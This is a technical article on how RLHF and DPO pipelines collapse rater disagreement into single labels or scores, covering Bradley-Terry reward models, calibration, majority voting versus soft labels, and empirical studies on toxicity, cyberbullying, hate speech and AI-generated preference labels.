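# Where alignment pipelines reduce uncertainty to a single value, and what it costs

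## How an alignment pipeline turns many judgments into one number

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, much of this work comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. A pretrained model writes fluently but tends to reproduce what its training text contained, including harmful material. Nobody has managed to write a formula for helpfulness or harmlessness, but people can recognise a good answer. Developers therefore collect judgments on examples of a model's output and train the model to produce more of what the judges preferred. The best known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

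The judgments are rarely unanimous, and the estimates that developers build on them are never exact. Yet nearly every stage replaces the whole spread with a single value, such as a majority vote, an average score, the most likely verdict, or a pass or fail. This replacement is a collapse, and the value that remains is a point estimate. The choice of value matters because the mean and the mode (the most common value) can rank the same options differently. Whether to keep the spread alongside the value is a separate decision. The spread, such as an error bar on a reward model's score, helps only if a later step uses it, which statisticians call propagating the uncertainty.

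### The steps of the pipeline

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of the pipeline as four steps. First, people rank several outputs of a language model. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority rule. They then train a reward model on the rankings so that it can score any output. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces outputs with higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives figures for the recipe that became standard around the release of ChatGPT: about 10,000 examples to teach the model to answer questions, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages and use automatic checkers to provide rewards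 for mathematics and code, but they still include training on preferences.

At the comparison step, a rater, who may be a person or another model, sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The vote doesn't record how strong the preference is, so a rater who finds a response slightly clearer and another who finds it dangerous each cast one vote. If several raters judge the same pair, their votes show whether they disagree. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent deployments use the majority's choice as the label and disregard the other votes as noise. This discards the share of votes each response received before training begins.

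The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns one number for a prompt and a response. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′))

Here y and y′ are two responses to the same prompt, P is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y, and r(y) is the reward of y. The function sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, P is 50 per cent. If r(y) is higher by 1, P is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, P is 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves P unchanged, because P depends only on the difference between rewards. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen)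 − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

In this model, a vote of six to four corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between two responses' scores, provided that the developers include all ten votes and not just the majority's verdict. But the gap would be the same whether one person wavered or ten people disagreed. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a shared truth. The model also gives each response a single number, with no measure of the evidence behind it, whether the response resembles thousands of rated examples or none.

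The next step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, considered as a rule for choosing responses. The usual objective is

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, r(x, y) is the reward of that response to that prompt, and E is the average over prompts and responses. π(·|x) is the policy's probability distribution over all possible responses to x, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it equals zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to chase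 reward. (Halpern and colleagues define β the other way up, so that a larger value means a stronger push.)

If nothing limits what the policy can represent, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of about 20, so a seemingly minor error in the reward model can cause a large change in behaviour. The objective does not take into account how certain anyone is of r.

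Judges and tests then evaluate the finished model. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares responses. It assigns a probability to every possible verdict, but evaluators commonly record only the most probable one. A safety test may sample one response to each prompt and mark it safe or unsafe, which misses how much responses to the same prompt vary. A benchmark average has a margin of error, but this information is lost unless someone reports it, and a release decision may depend only on whether the average is above or below a threshold.

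### Disagreement, ignorance and calibration

Aleatoric uncertainty, or disagreement, is real variation among raters or outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, comes from limited data or a poor model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can say whether a tossed coin will land heads. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can easily find out.

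Suppose six of ten raters prefer one response to another. The 60 per cent describes disagreement among raters, and if the whole population is split the same way, asking more people will not push the figure towards 0 or 100. But with only ten raters, the share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which reflects ignorance of how the population is split. With a thousand raters, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points.

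*RewardUQ* (2026), which presents a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, splits the variance of a vote into the sum of ignorance and disagreement. Ignorance is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models, and disagreement is the average variance of the vote under each of those models. Suppose a developer thinks the true share is either 50 or 70 per cent, at even odds. The best single prediction is 60 per cent, and the variance of one vote is 0.24, of which 0.01 is ignorance and 0.23 is disagreement. Another developer, who thinks the share is either 20 or 100 per cent at even odds, has the same prediction and total variance, but ignorance accounts for 0.16 of it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed reward and a random vote, so all the disagreement is in the vote, and any remaining uncertainty about the reward is ignorance.

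The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping classes can become separable when another feature is added to the data, and disagreement among raters may likewise depend on something knowable, such as their expertise. Some of the spread in ratings may also have little to do with the response being rated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that people give answers even when they hold no opinion, and that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

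A probability is only worth keeping if it is trustworthy, and the usual test is calibration. A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs in which it gives one response a 70 per cent chance of winning, raters prefer that response in 70 per cent. A model can pass this test and still be useless, for example by answering 50 per cent to every pair. The Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), also reflects how well a forecaster tells cases apart. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For an event that happens 60 per cent of the time, a forecast of 0.6 has the lowest possible expected score, 0.24, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.40.

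### Ten raters and three responses

Suppose now that ten raters score the harm in three responses on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (severe).

| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Raters who see severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | six 0s, four 5s | 2.0 | 0 | 4 of 10 |
| B | ten 1s | 1.0 | 1 | none |
| C | ten 2s | 2.0 | 2 | none |

A is the least harmful of the three by majority vote, because the same six of the ten raters judge it less harmful than both B and C. B is the least harmful by the mean, at 1.0, against 2.0 for both A and C. Both calculations are correct. The mean treats A and C as equally harmful, although four of the ten raters see severe harm in A and none see it in C.

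No value is best in general, as Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. The mean is the best point estimate under squared error and the median is the best under absolute error, so A's harm score is 2 or 0 depending on the penalty for being wrong. Gneiting advises announcing the penalty in advance or asking for a named quantity such as the mean.

A reward model trained on comparisons would produce another result. Suppose it trains on every rater's vote for every pair. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent (four of ten votes when paired with A and all ten when paired with C), and C wins 20 per cent. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each response, Bradley-Terry rewards rank the responses by their share of wins, so B comes first. If the developers reduce each pair to its majority label before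 training, A beats both B and C, so it comes first instead.

Fitting the rewards to all the votes puts B about 0.3 above A, and A about 1.2 above C. The model therefore predicts that 42 per cent of raters prefer A to B, but 60 per cent actually do. It also scores A far above C, although the two have the same mean harm.

### When one number is enough

Reducing uncertainty to a single number loses nothing when the later step needs only an expected value and the number is a good estimate of it. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) makes this argument for costs that are linear in the unknown quantity. If a decision w costs c times w, and c is uncertain, then the expected cost is w times the mean of c, so two distributions of c with the same mean lead to the same decision. The policy's training objective fits this case because its reward term is an average of the reward r. A developer who was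 unsure of the true rewards but knew the expected reward of every response could use those expected values as r, and knowing the spread as well would not change the optimal policy.

Good estimates of that kind are hard to get. In the ten-rater example, the fitted rewards estimate mean harm poorly, and more votes would not improve them, because the comparisons never recorded how bad the four raters thought A was. Averaging also depends on the assumption that the raters are measuring the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues think that disagreement is mostly random error, and that aggregation recovers the signal, when raters share an understanding of the question, hold stable views about it and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meet these conditions. Coyne thinks that whether to reduce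 the votes to a majority answer depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, or report on a matter of fact, a yes or no from the majority can be defensible. If the developers want to know what a community finds offensive, they need the share of votes, because the spread of opinion is what they are trying to measure.

Even a perfect estimate of the mean is not enough when losses are not linear. If the damage from a response equals the square of its harm score, the expected damage is 4 for C and 10 for A, though both have a mean score of 2. Liu uses the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. If running out costs more per copy than having copies left over, the seller should order more than the median demand, and how much more depends on the shape of the demand distribution.

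*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when the highest of many estimates is selected, its true value tends to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Selecting this way therefore also calls for knowing the spread of the estimates.

A developer also cannot decide from point estimates alone where to gather more information. The two developers in the example both predicted 60 per cent, but the one torn between 20 and 100 stands to learn far more from another batch of votes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It does matter when that person can wait, collect data or hand the case to an expert. The value of more information also depends on how close the decision is. Liu imagines a driver choosing between a road with a known cost and a road whose cost varies with conditions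 such as the weather. Further observations are most useful near the conditions under which the two roads cost the same. Observations far from those conditions still improve the prediction, but the driver would have taken the same road without them.

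## Majority voting over human raters

Alignment pipelines first reduce uncertainty to a single value when developers turn several people's ratings of a response into one label. Suppose three people rate a response's toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores are 1, 1 and 5. A majority vote records a 1 and discards the 5. Averaging gives 2.3, or 2 after rounding to the scale, which takes the 5 into account but hides the disagreement. Consensus filtering removes the response from the dataset because the raters disagreed, leaving only responses that raters agreed on. A developer who pays for only one rater gets a 1 or a 5, depending on the rater, and never learns that others would disagree.

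Developers can also keep all three ratings in the dataset, either as separate training examples or as a soft label, which gives each score its share of the votes (here two thirds for 1 and one third for 5). If the scores are 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, and the developers have to break the tie, for instance at random.

Raters often have to name a single winner, which discards information before anyone counts the votes. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each prompt. For 79 per cent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, so a developer who kept only the most widely accepted one would have discarded an acceptable answer. But the participants accepted 65 per cent of all the responses they saw, and random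 acceptance at that rate would have produced the same pattern for about 80 per cent of prompts. The result shows that many prompts have several acceptable answers, but not that the discarded answers represent distinct cultural viewpoints. For that claim, Chua and colleagues rely on the participants' written reasons.

### Five rules compared

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of rule affects a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered 1,761 responses, with an average of 3.1 raters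 each. On each quality, raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the responses.

The researchers used the toxicity ratings to build five datasets, one for each rule. They trained seven open models on each dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score from the models before DPO. The label counts follow from the totals above.

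| Rule | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also leaves about three times as many labels to train on, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from preserving disagreement. Comparing averaging with majority voting is cleaner, because both leave one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity 45 per cent more than majority voting did. Keeping every rating reduced it only 6 per cent more than averaging, and Ali and colleagues describe these two rules as performing comparably.

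Averaging discards the spread, as majority voting does, so most of the advantage in this experiment seems to come from using the mean instead of the mode. The results offer little evidence that keeping the spread also helps.

The study's conditions also put majority voting at a disadvantage. With about three raters and a five-point scale, ties must have been common, and when a response had only two raters and they disagreed, its majority label was chosen at random from their two ratings. That may be why majority voting barely outperformed a single rater. The gap between the average and the majority might be narrower with ten raters or a simpler scale. The poor result for full consensus is also hard to interpret, because the rule removed about 85 per cent of the responses. The label counts are only a rough guide to the amount of training data, since DPO needs pairs of responses and the paper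 does not give the number of pairs for each rule.

Even with every rating kept, reducing the scale from five points to three shrank the change in toxicity from −0.242 to −0.225. A yes-or-no scale, which also meant dropping the neutral ratings, shrank it to −0.198. The choice of raters mattered too. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

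All these figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Ali and colleagues checked those scores against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85 per cent agreement across toxicity and emotional awareness. A lower toxicity score also doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to what the raters thought, because a model could score well by becoming more cautious than most of them wanted.

### Predicting how raters will split

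In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models that grade the severity of cyberbullying match human raters. Five crowd workers had rated each comment in a large Instagram collection as "not cyberbullying", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The main dataset contains the 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level had the most votes. The workers were unanimous on only 4.1 per cent of these comments. On another 20 per cent, no severity level had more than two of the five votes, so fewer than half the workers had chosen the "majority" label. Disagreement was less common in the full collection, which includes 95,308 comments that did not count as cyberbullying.

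Accuracy against the majority label hardly separated the better models. The researchers compared 11 systems using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each severity level equal weight. The top five all scored between 0.68 and 0.70.

The models differed much more in how well they predicted the workers' votes. Bisharat and colleagues measured this with a version of the Brier score that sums the squared differences between the predicted and actual vote shares. Suppose three workers call a comment moderate and two call it severe. A model that predicts 100 per cent moderate scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, one that predicts 90 per cent moderate and 10 per cent severe scores 0.18, and one that predicts the 60–40 split scores 0. No model could average 0, though, because five votes are a small sample, and even a perfect prediction of how the whole pool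 of workers would divide would not match every set of five. In simulations, this noise floor was 0.069.

A model trained on majority labels scored 0.294, mainly because it was overconfident. The researchers improved it in stages:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the model's raw output scores by one number before converting them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. The researchers fitted the number to the majority labels, so this step used no information about how the workers had split. The Brier score fell to 0.182.
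- **A more flexible adjustment** takes the logarithms of the three probabilities, multiplies them by a 3-by-3 matrix, adds three constants and converts the results back into probabilities. It can learn, for example, that comments the model calls moderate often attract some votes for mild. Fitted to the majority labels, its 12 parameters reduced the score to 0.164. Fitted to the vote shares, they reduced it to 0.144.
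- **Training on the vote shares** required a new copy of the model. With the flexible adjustment applied as well, it scored 0.137. Without the adjustment it scored 0.155, which is worse than the majority-trained model with it.

The total improvement was 0.157, of which 0.130 required only the majority labels. Most of the problem was overconfidence, which developers can correct after training. The vote shares added a little information, which accounted for the remaining 0.027.

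Bisharat and colleagues got the same score, 0.146, whether they fitted the adjustment to five votes per comment or to one. This makes sense if the single vote comes from a randomly chosen worker. If 60 per cent of workers would call a comment moderate, a random worker will do so 60 per cent of the time, so single votes preserve the proportions over thousands of comments. Majority labels distort them, because a 60–40 split counts as moderate every time. Checking how well a model predicts the splits still requires several votes per comment.

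The researchers repeated the experiment on EPIC, a dataset of judgments about irony, and ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse directed at conversational AI systems. The table below shows how much of the gap between the starting score and the noise floor each stage had closed.

| Stage | Severity | Irony | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 50% | 63% | 27% |
| Adjustment fitted to vote shares | 67% | 63% | 22% |
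| Training on vote shares and adjustment | 70% | 67% | 32% |

Temperature scaling provided most of the achievable improvement on all three datasets, and training on vote shares added a few points on each. The flexible adjustment outperformed temperature scaling only on the original dataset, and it was slightly worse on ConvAbuse. The percentages depend on the noise floor, which may be lower than a model that sees only the text can reach. A higher floor would raise all the percentages without changing the order of the steps.

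Better predictions on average did not help much with individual comments. When Bisharat and colleagues used a model's uncertainty to pick out the comments that divided the workers, it performed close to chance (0.54, where 0.5 is chance). Training on vote shares also did not help with the 487 comments whose majority label was "severe", where errors may matter most.

EPIC records whether each rater is a man or a woman, so the effect of training on vote shares can be measured for each group. Men and women labelled similar shares of the texts ironic (32 and 30 per cent), but their majority verdicts differed on 26 per cent of the items. After calibration, the majority-trained model had a Brier score of 0.212 for men's votes and 0.249 for women's. Training on vote shares improved these to 0.205 and 0.244. The gap between the groups barely changed (0.037 before, 0.038 after) because the model still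 makes one prediction per text, which cannot match both groups when their votes differ. Some of the gap may also reflect sampling noise, which is greater for a group with fewer or more varied votes.

### Better labels or softer ones

Collecting more votes can improve a model by correcting wrong labels, even if the developers then discard the spread of votes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from the benefit of soft labels. They asked 480 people to relabel handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, along with synthetic digits designed to be ambiguous. About six raters judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The new majority differed from the original label for about 3 per cent of the MNIST images and 33 per cent of the synthetic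 ones.

The researchers then trained small neural networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new soft labels. The two sets of new labels agree on the most likely digit, so any difference in results between them comes from the spread in the soft labels. On the MNIST images that divided raters, soft labels raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points over the new majority labels, measured against the original labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the greater benefit was in calibration, especially on difficult images. Digits are a simpler case than toxicity because the writer usually had a specific digit in mind.

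*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (2026) reports similar findings for subjective tasks with graded rating scales. It proposes training on the full distribution of ratings instead of an average or a yes-or-no label. In its experiments, this improved calibration, matched or exceeded the predictive performance of the usual methods, and greatly reduced the need for adjustments after training. This fits the results of Bisharat and colleagues, whose model trained on vote shares was already much better calibrated before any adjustment. They also show that a developer can get most of the benefit without retraining an existing model.

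Soft labels improved accuracy less in a study of hate speech. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 950 of the posts in the test set, and for 43 per cent of those they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. A model trained on majority labels was right about 80 per cent of the time when raters agreed and 58 per cent when they did not. A model trained on soft labels had almost identical results. A third model, which learned to predict 106 raters separately and averaged the predictions, did slightly worse on the disputed posts, at 55 per cent.

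These accuracy figures count the majority label as correct, so some of the drop is inevitable. When raters split two to one, a third of them disagree with the "correct" answer. The models' confidence in their mistakes is more informative. Keeping the votes didn't improve accuracy, but it lowered this confidence. For mistakes on the boundary between hateful and offensive, average confidence was 71 per cent for the majority-trained model, 65 per cent with soft labels and 50 per cent when raters were predicted separately.

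### Whether a vote share can serve as a probability

The share of raters who choose a label can be a poor estimate of the probability that the label is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab et al., 2026) tested majority voting on 39 datasets of human ratings with known reference answers and found it underconfident, meaning that its winning labels were right more often than their vote shares implied. Suppose nine raters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The winning answer gets about 72 per cent of the votes on average, but it is correct 90 per cent of the time because wrong votes tend to be outvoted. With more raters, the vote share stays near 70 per cent while the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 per cent. The paper proves more generally that, as the number of raters grows, vote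 shares become calibrated only if the average rater is almost always right.

More elaborate methods were instead overconfident. One was Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method that estimates how often each rater confuses one label with another and gives more weight to reliable raters. The others were GLAD, another statistical method, and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on synthetic ratings. A likely reason is that such methods often assume raters make mistakes independently. If several raters are misled by the same example, the method counts their shared mistake as several pieces of evidence.

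On average, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and between 12.5 and 13.7 points for the other three methods. Temperature scaling, fitted to examples with known answers, reduced the gap to between 4.3 and 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene and CrowdFM and to 6.1 for GLAD, but only to 10.6 for majority voting. Blending the vote shares with Dawid-Skene's probabilities before scaling reduced the majority-voting gap to 8.5.

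This kind of correction applies only to questions with a right answer. If ten people check whether a response contains a factual error, a vote of seven to three may justify more than 70 per cent confidence in the majority's answer. If they say whether they find a joke offensive, the vote share needs no correction because it already estimates the share of people who find it offensive.

### Votes without a stable opinion behind them

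The case for keeping every vote is weaker if many of the dissenting votes are mistakes. HateXplain offers some evidence that they are not, because its raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58 per cent of those pairs, more than half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs chose exactly the same words. Careless reading is unlikely to produce so much overlap. The raters seem to have noticed the same insult but judged it differently. However, one vote from each rater cannot show whether they would choose the same label again.

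Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of consistency in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these involved no real opinion and 14 an opinion formed on the spot, which depended on what the rater happened to notice. Four looked like errors in carrying out the task, and only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. In PluriHarms, raters saw differently worded prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 17 per cent of comparisons between such prompts, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

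In PluriHarms, such errors leaned in one direction, so they would not tend to cancel out as random errors do. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter based on consistency may favour strict raters whether or not they are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. The crowd workers in the cyberbullying dataset had to pass attention checks, but Bisharat and colleagues chose not to also filter the labels by each worker's reliability, arguing that this would impose a view of whose judgments are valid.

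Unstable votes can distort soft labels even when the majority label is correct. Suppose 90 per cent of people with a settled view consider a response harmful, but three in ten raters have no view and answer at random. About 78 per cent of votes will then be "harmful", so the majority label is still correct, but a soft label makes the response look more contested than it is. If only 60 per cent of people with a settled view consider the response harmful, and the raters without a view all answer "harmless", the "harmful" share falls to 42 per cent and the majority label is wrong as well.

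A developer can therefore keep every vote in the dataset without giving each one equal weight in training. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting ratings that reflect no opinion, improving questions that people interpret in different ways, and preserving disagreement between people whose views are stable. This requires individual votes, a record of who cast them, and some repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person.

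## Hard and soft preference labels in training

In a reward model's training loss, the label on each comparison determines how far apart the two rewards should be. A hard label records only which response won. If developers keep only the majority's answer, a response that 51 per cent of raters prefer gets the same target as one that 99 per cent prefer. A soft label uses the percentage itself as the target.

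### The two losses

Let Δ = r(y) − r(y′) be the gap between the rewards of two responses. If the hard label names y as the winner, the loss is

hard loss = −log sigmoid(Δ)

If the soft label is p, the share of raters who prefer y, the loss is

soft loss = −p · log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − sigmoid(Δ))

The slope of the soft loss with respect to the gap Δ is sigmoid(Δ) − p. Training therefore widens the gap when the model's predicted probability is below p and narrows it when the prediction is above p. It settles where the two are equal, at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.04 for a 51 per cent preference, 0.85 for 70 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent.

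A hard label is the special case p = 1. The slope is then negative at every finite gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, and the loss itself sets no limit on the gap. The slope does flatten as the gap widens, and at a gap of 4.6 it is a fiftieth as steep as at zero. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's gaps.

Hard labels cause this problem only when an example gets the same label every time. If seven of ten raters prefer y and the dataset includes each vote separately, the average loss over the ten votes equals the soft-label loss for p = 0.7. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove more generally that drawing a fresh hard label from the vote shares on each pass through the data has the same expected loss as using the shares directly. Sampling adds some noise, most of it on the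 examples that divide raters.

### DPO when every preference looks certain

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) applies the same cross-entropy loss to the policy without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward gap with β · ℓ, where

ℓ = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))

This ℓ measures how much training has changed the log-odds between the two responses. The model fits a soft label p exactly when ℓ = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

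Many datasets hold only one comparison per prompt. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that DPO treats this single vote as a 100 per cent preference, which requires an infinite reward gap. The policy can produce that gap only by driving the rejected response's probability to zero relative to the chosen one's. A larger β doesn't help, because infinity divided by β is still infinity. A separate reward model usually returns finite rewards, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO loses.

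Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, responded with identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that raters prefer the policy's responses, minus a KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a certain win is worth only a finite amount. For hard labels, the loss becomes

IPO loss = (ℓ − 1/(2β))²

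IPO stops the gap from growing without limit but still gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target overstates close preferences and understates clear ones. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives a version of IPO for soft labels, with the target (2p − 1)/(2β). Training IPO on every individual vote would lead to the same target, since squared error is lowest at the mean of the individual targets.

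The table shows the factor by which training would multiply the reference model's odds of y over y′ if it reached its target with β at 0.1.

| Raters who prefer y | DPO, hard | DPO, soft | IPO, hard | IPO, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | no limit | 1.5 | 148 | 1.1 |
| 70% | no limit | about 4,800 | 148 | 7.4 |
| 99% | no limit | about 10²⁰ | 148 | 134 |

A soft label alone does little to restrain DPO when β is small. With a larger β of 0.5, the 70 per cent preference would multiply the odds by only 5.4.

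Both losses depend only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that DPO and IPO both significantly lowered scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. A finite gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to where it started. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds that DPO fits the probability that a response wins a comparison, not the probability of the text, which pushes the model towards overconfidence in its outputs.

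### Early results with AI labels

Most of the direct evidence on soft preference labels dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models far weaker than today's. Developers rarely had several human votes per pair, so they used a language model's probabilities as soft labels.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) showed a model two responses and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful response, and asked for A or B. The probabilities the model gave the two letters became the soft label. The researchers generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. They report that soft labels gave "much better results than hard labels", and suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but they give no measured difference.

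When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, it usually committed to one response, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Clamping the probabilities to between 20 and 80 per cent helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40 and 60 per cent helped more. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

Clamping turns every confident verdict into 60 per cent, with a target gap of 0.41, so it cannot recover which pairs were close, and its benefit must come from the smaller gap. Label smoothing similarly gives every winner the same probability, such as 90 per cent. Clamping may also have changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because it applied to the AI's harmlessness labels but not to the human helpfulness labels in the same reward model.

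Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also took soft labels from a model's probabilities, using those it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the model's position bias. If the model gives a response 90 per cent when it comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second, the soft label is 60 per cent, although this uncertainty does not reflect disagreement among people.

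Human evaluators liked policies trained on these AI labels as much as policies trained on human labels, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. They rated 88 per cent of the AI-trained policy's responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the human-trained one. The two sets of labels differed in source as well as softness, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of softness. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels because they carry more information than a single winner.

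### Where soft labels disappointed

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* directly compared hard-label DPO, DPO with the soft loss, and a new method called GDPO, which multiplies the gap inside the hard loss by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. The researchers found that AI labels for popular preference datasets clustered between 95 and 100 per cent, so they built new pairs that were harder to separate. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, supplied the probabilities, which the researchers rounded to a winner to get the hard labels.

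The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each trained model beat a reference response from PaLM 2-L. The last row uses planning data without the high-confidence labels (roughly 80 per cent and above).

| Task | Hard DPO | Soft DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpfulness | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmlessness | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Planning | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
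| Planning, modest labels | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Soft DPO lost to hard DPO on every task except summaries, and it lost most heavily where modest preferences were most common. Yet it was on average the best of the three methods at predicting which response the labeller would prefer. Hard DPO's prediction accuracy fell from 94 per cent on familiar pairs to 62 per cent on pairs that included GPT-4's responses.

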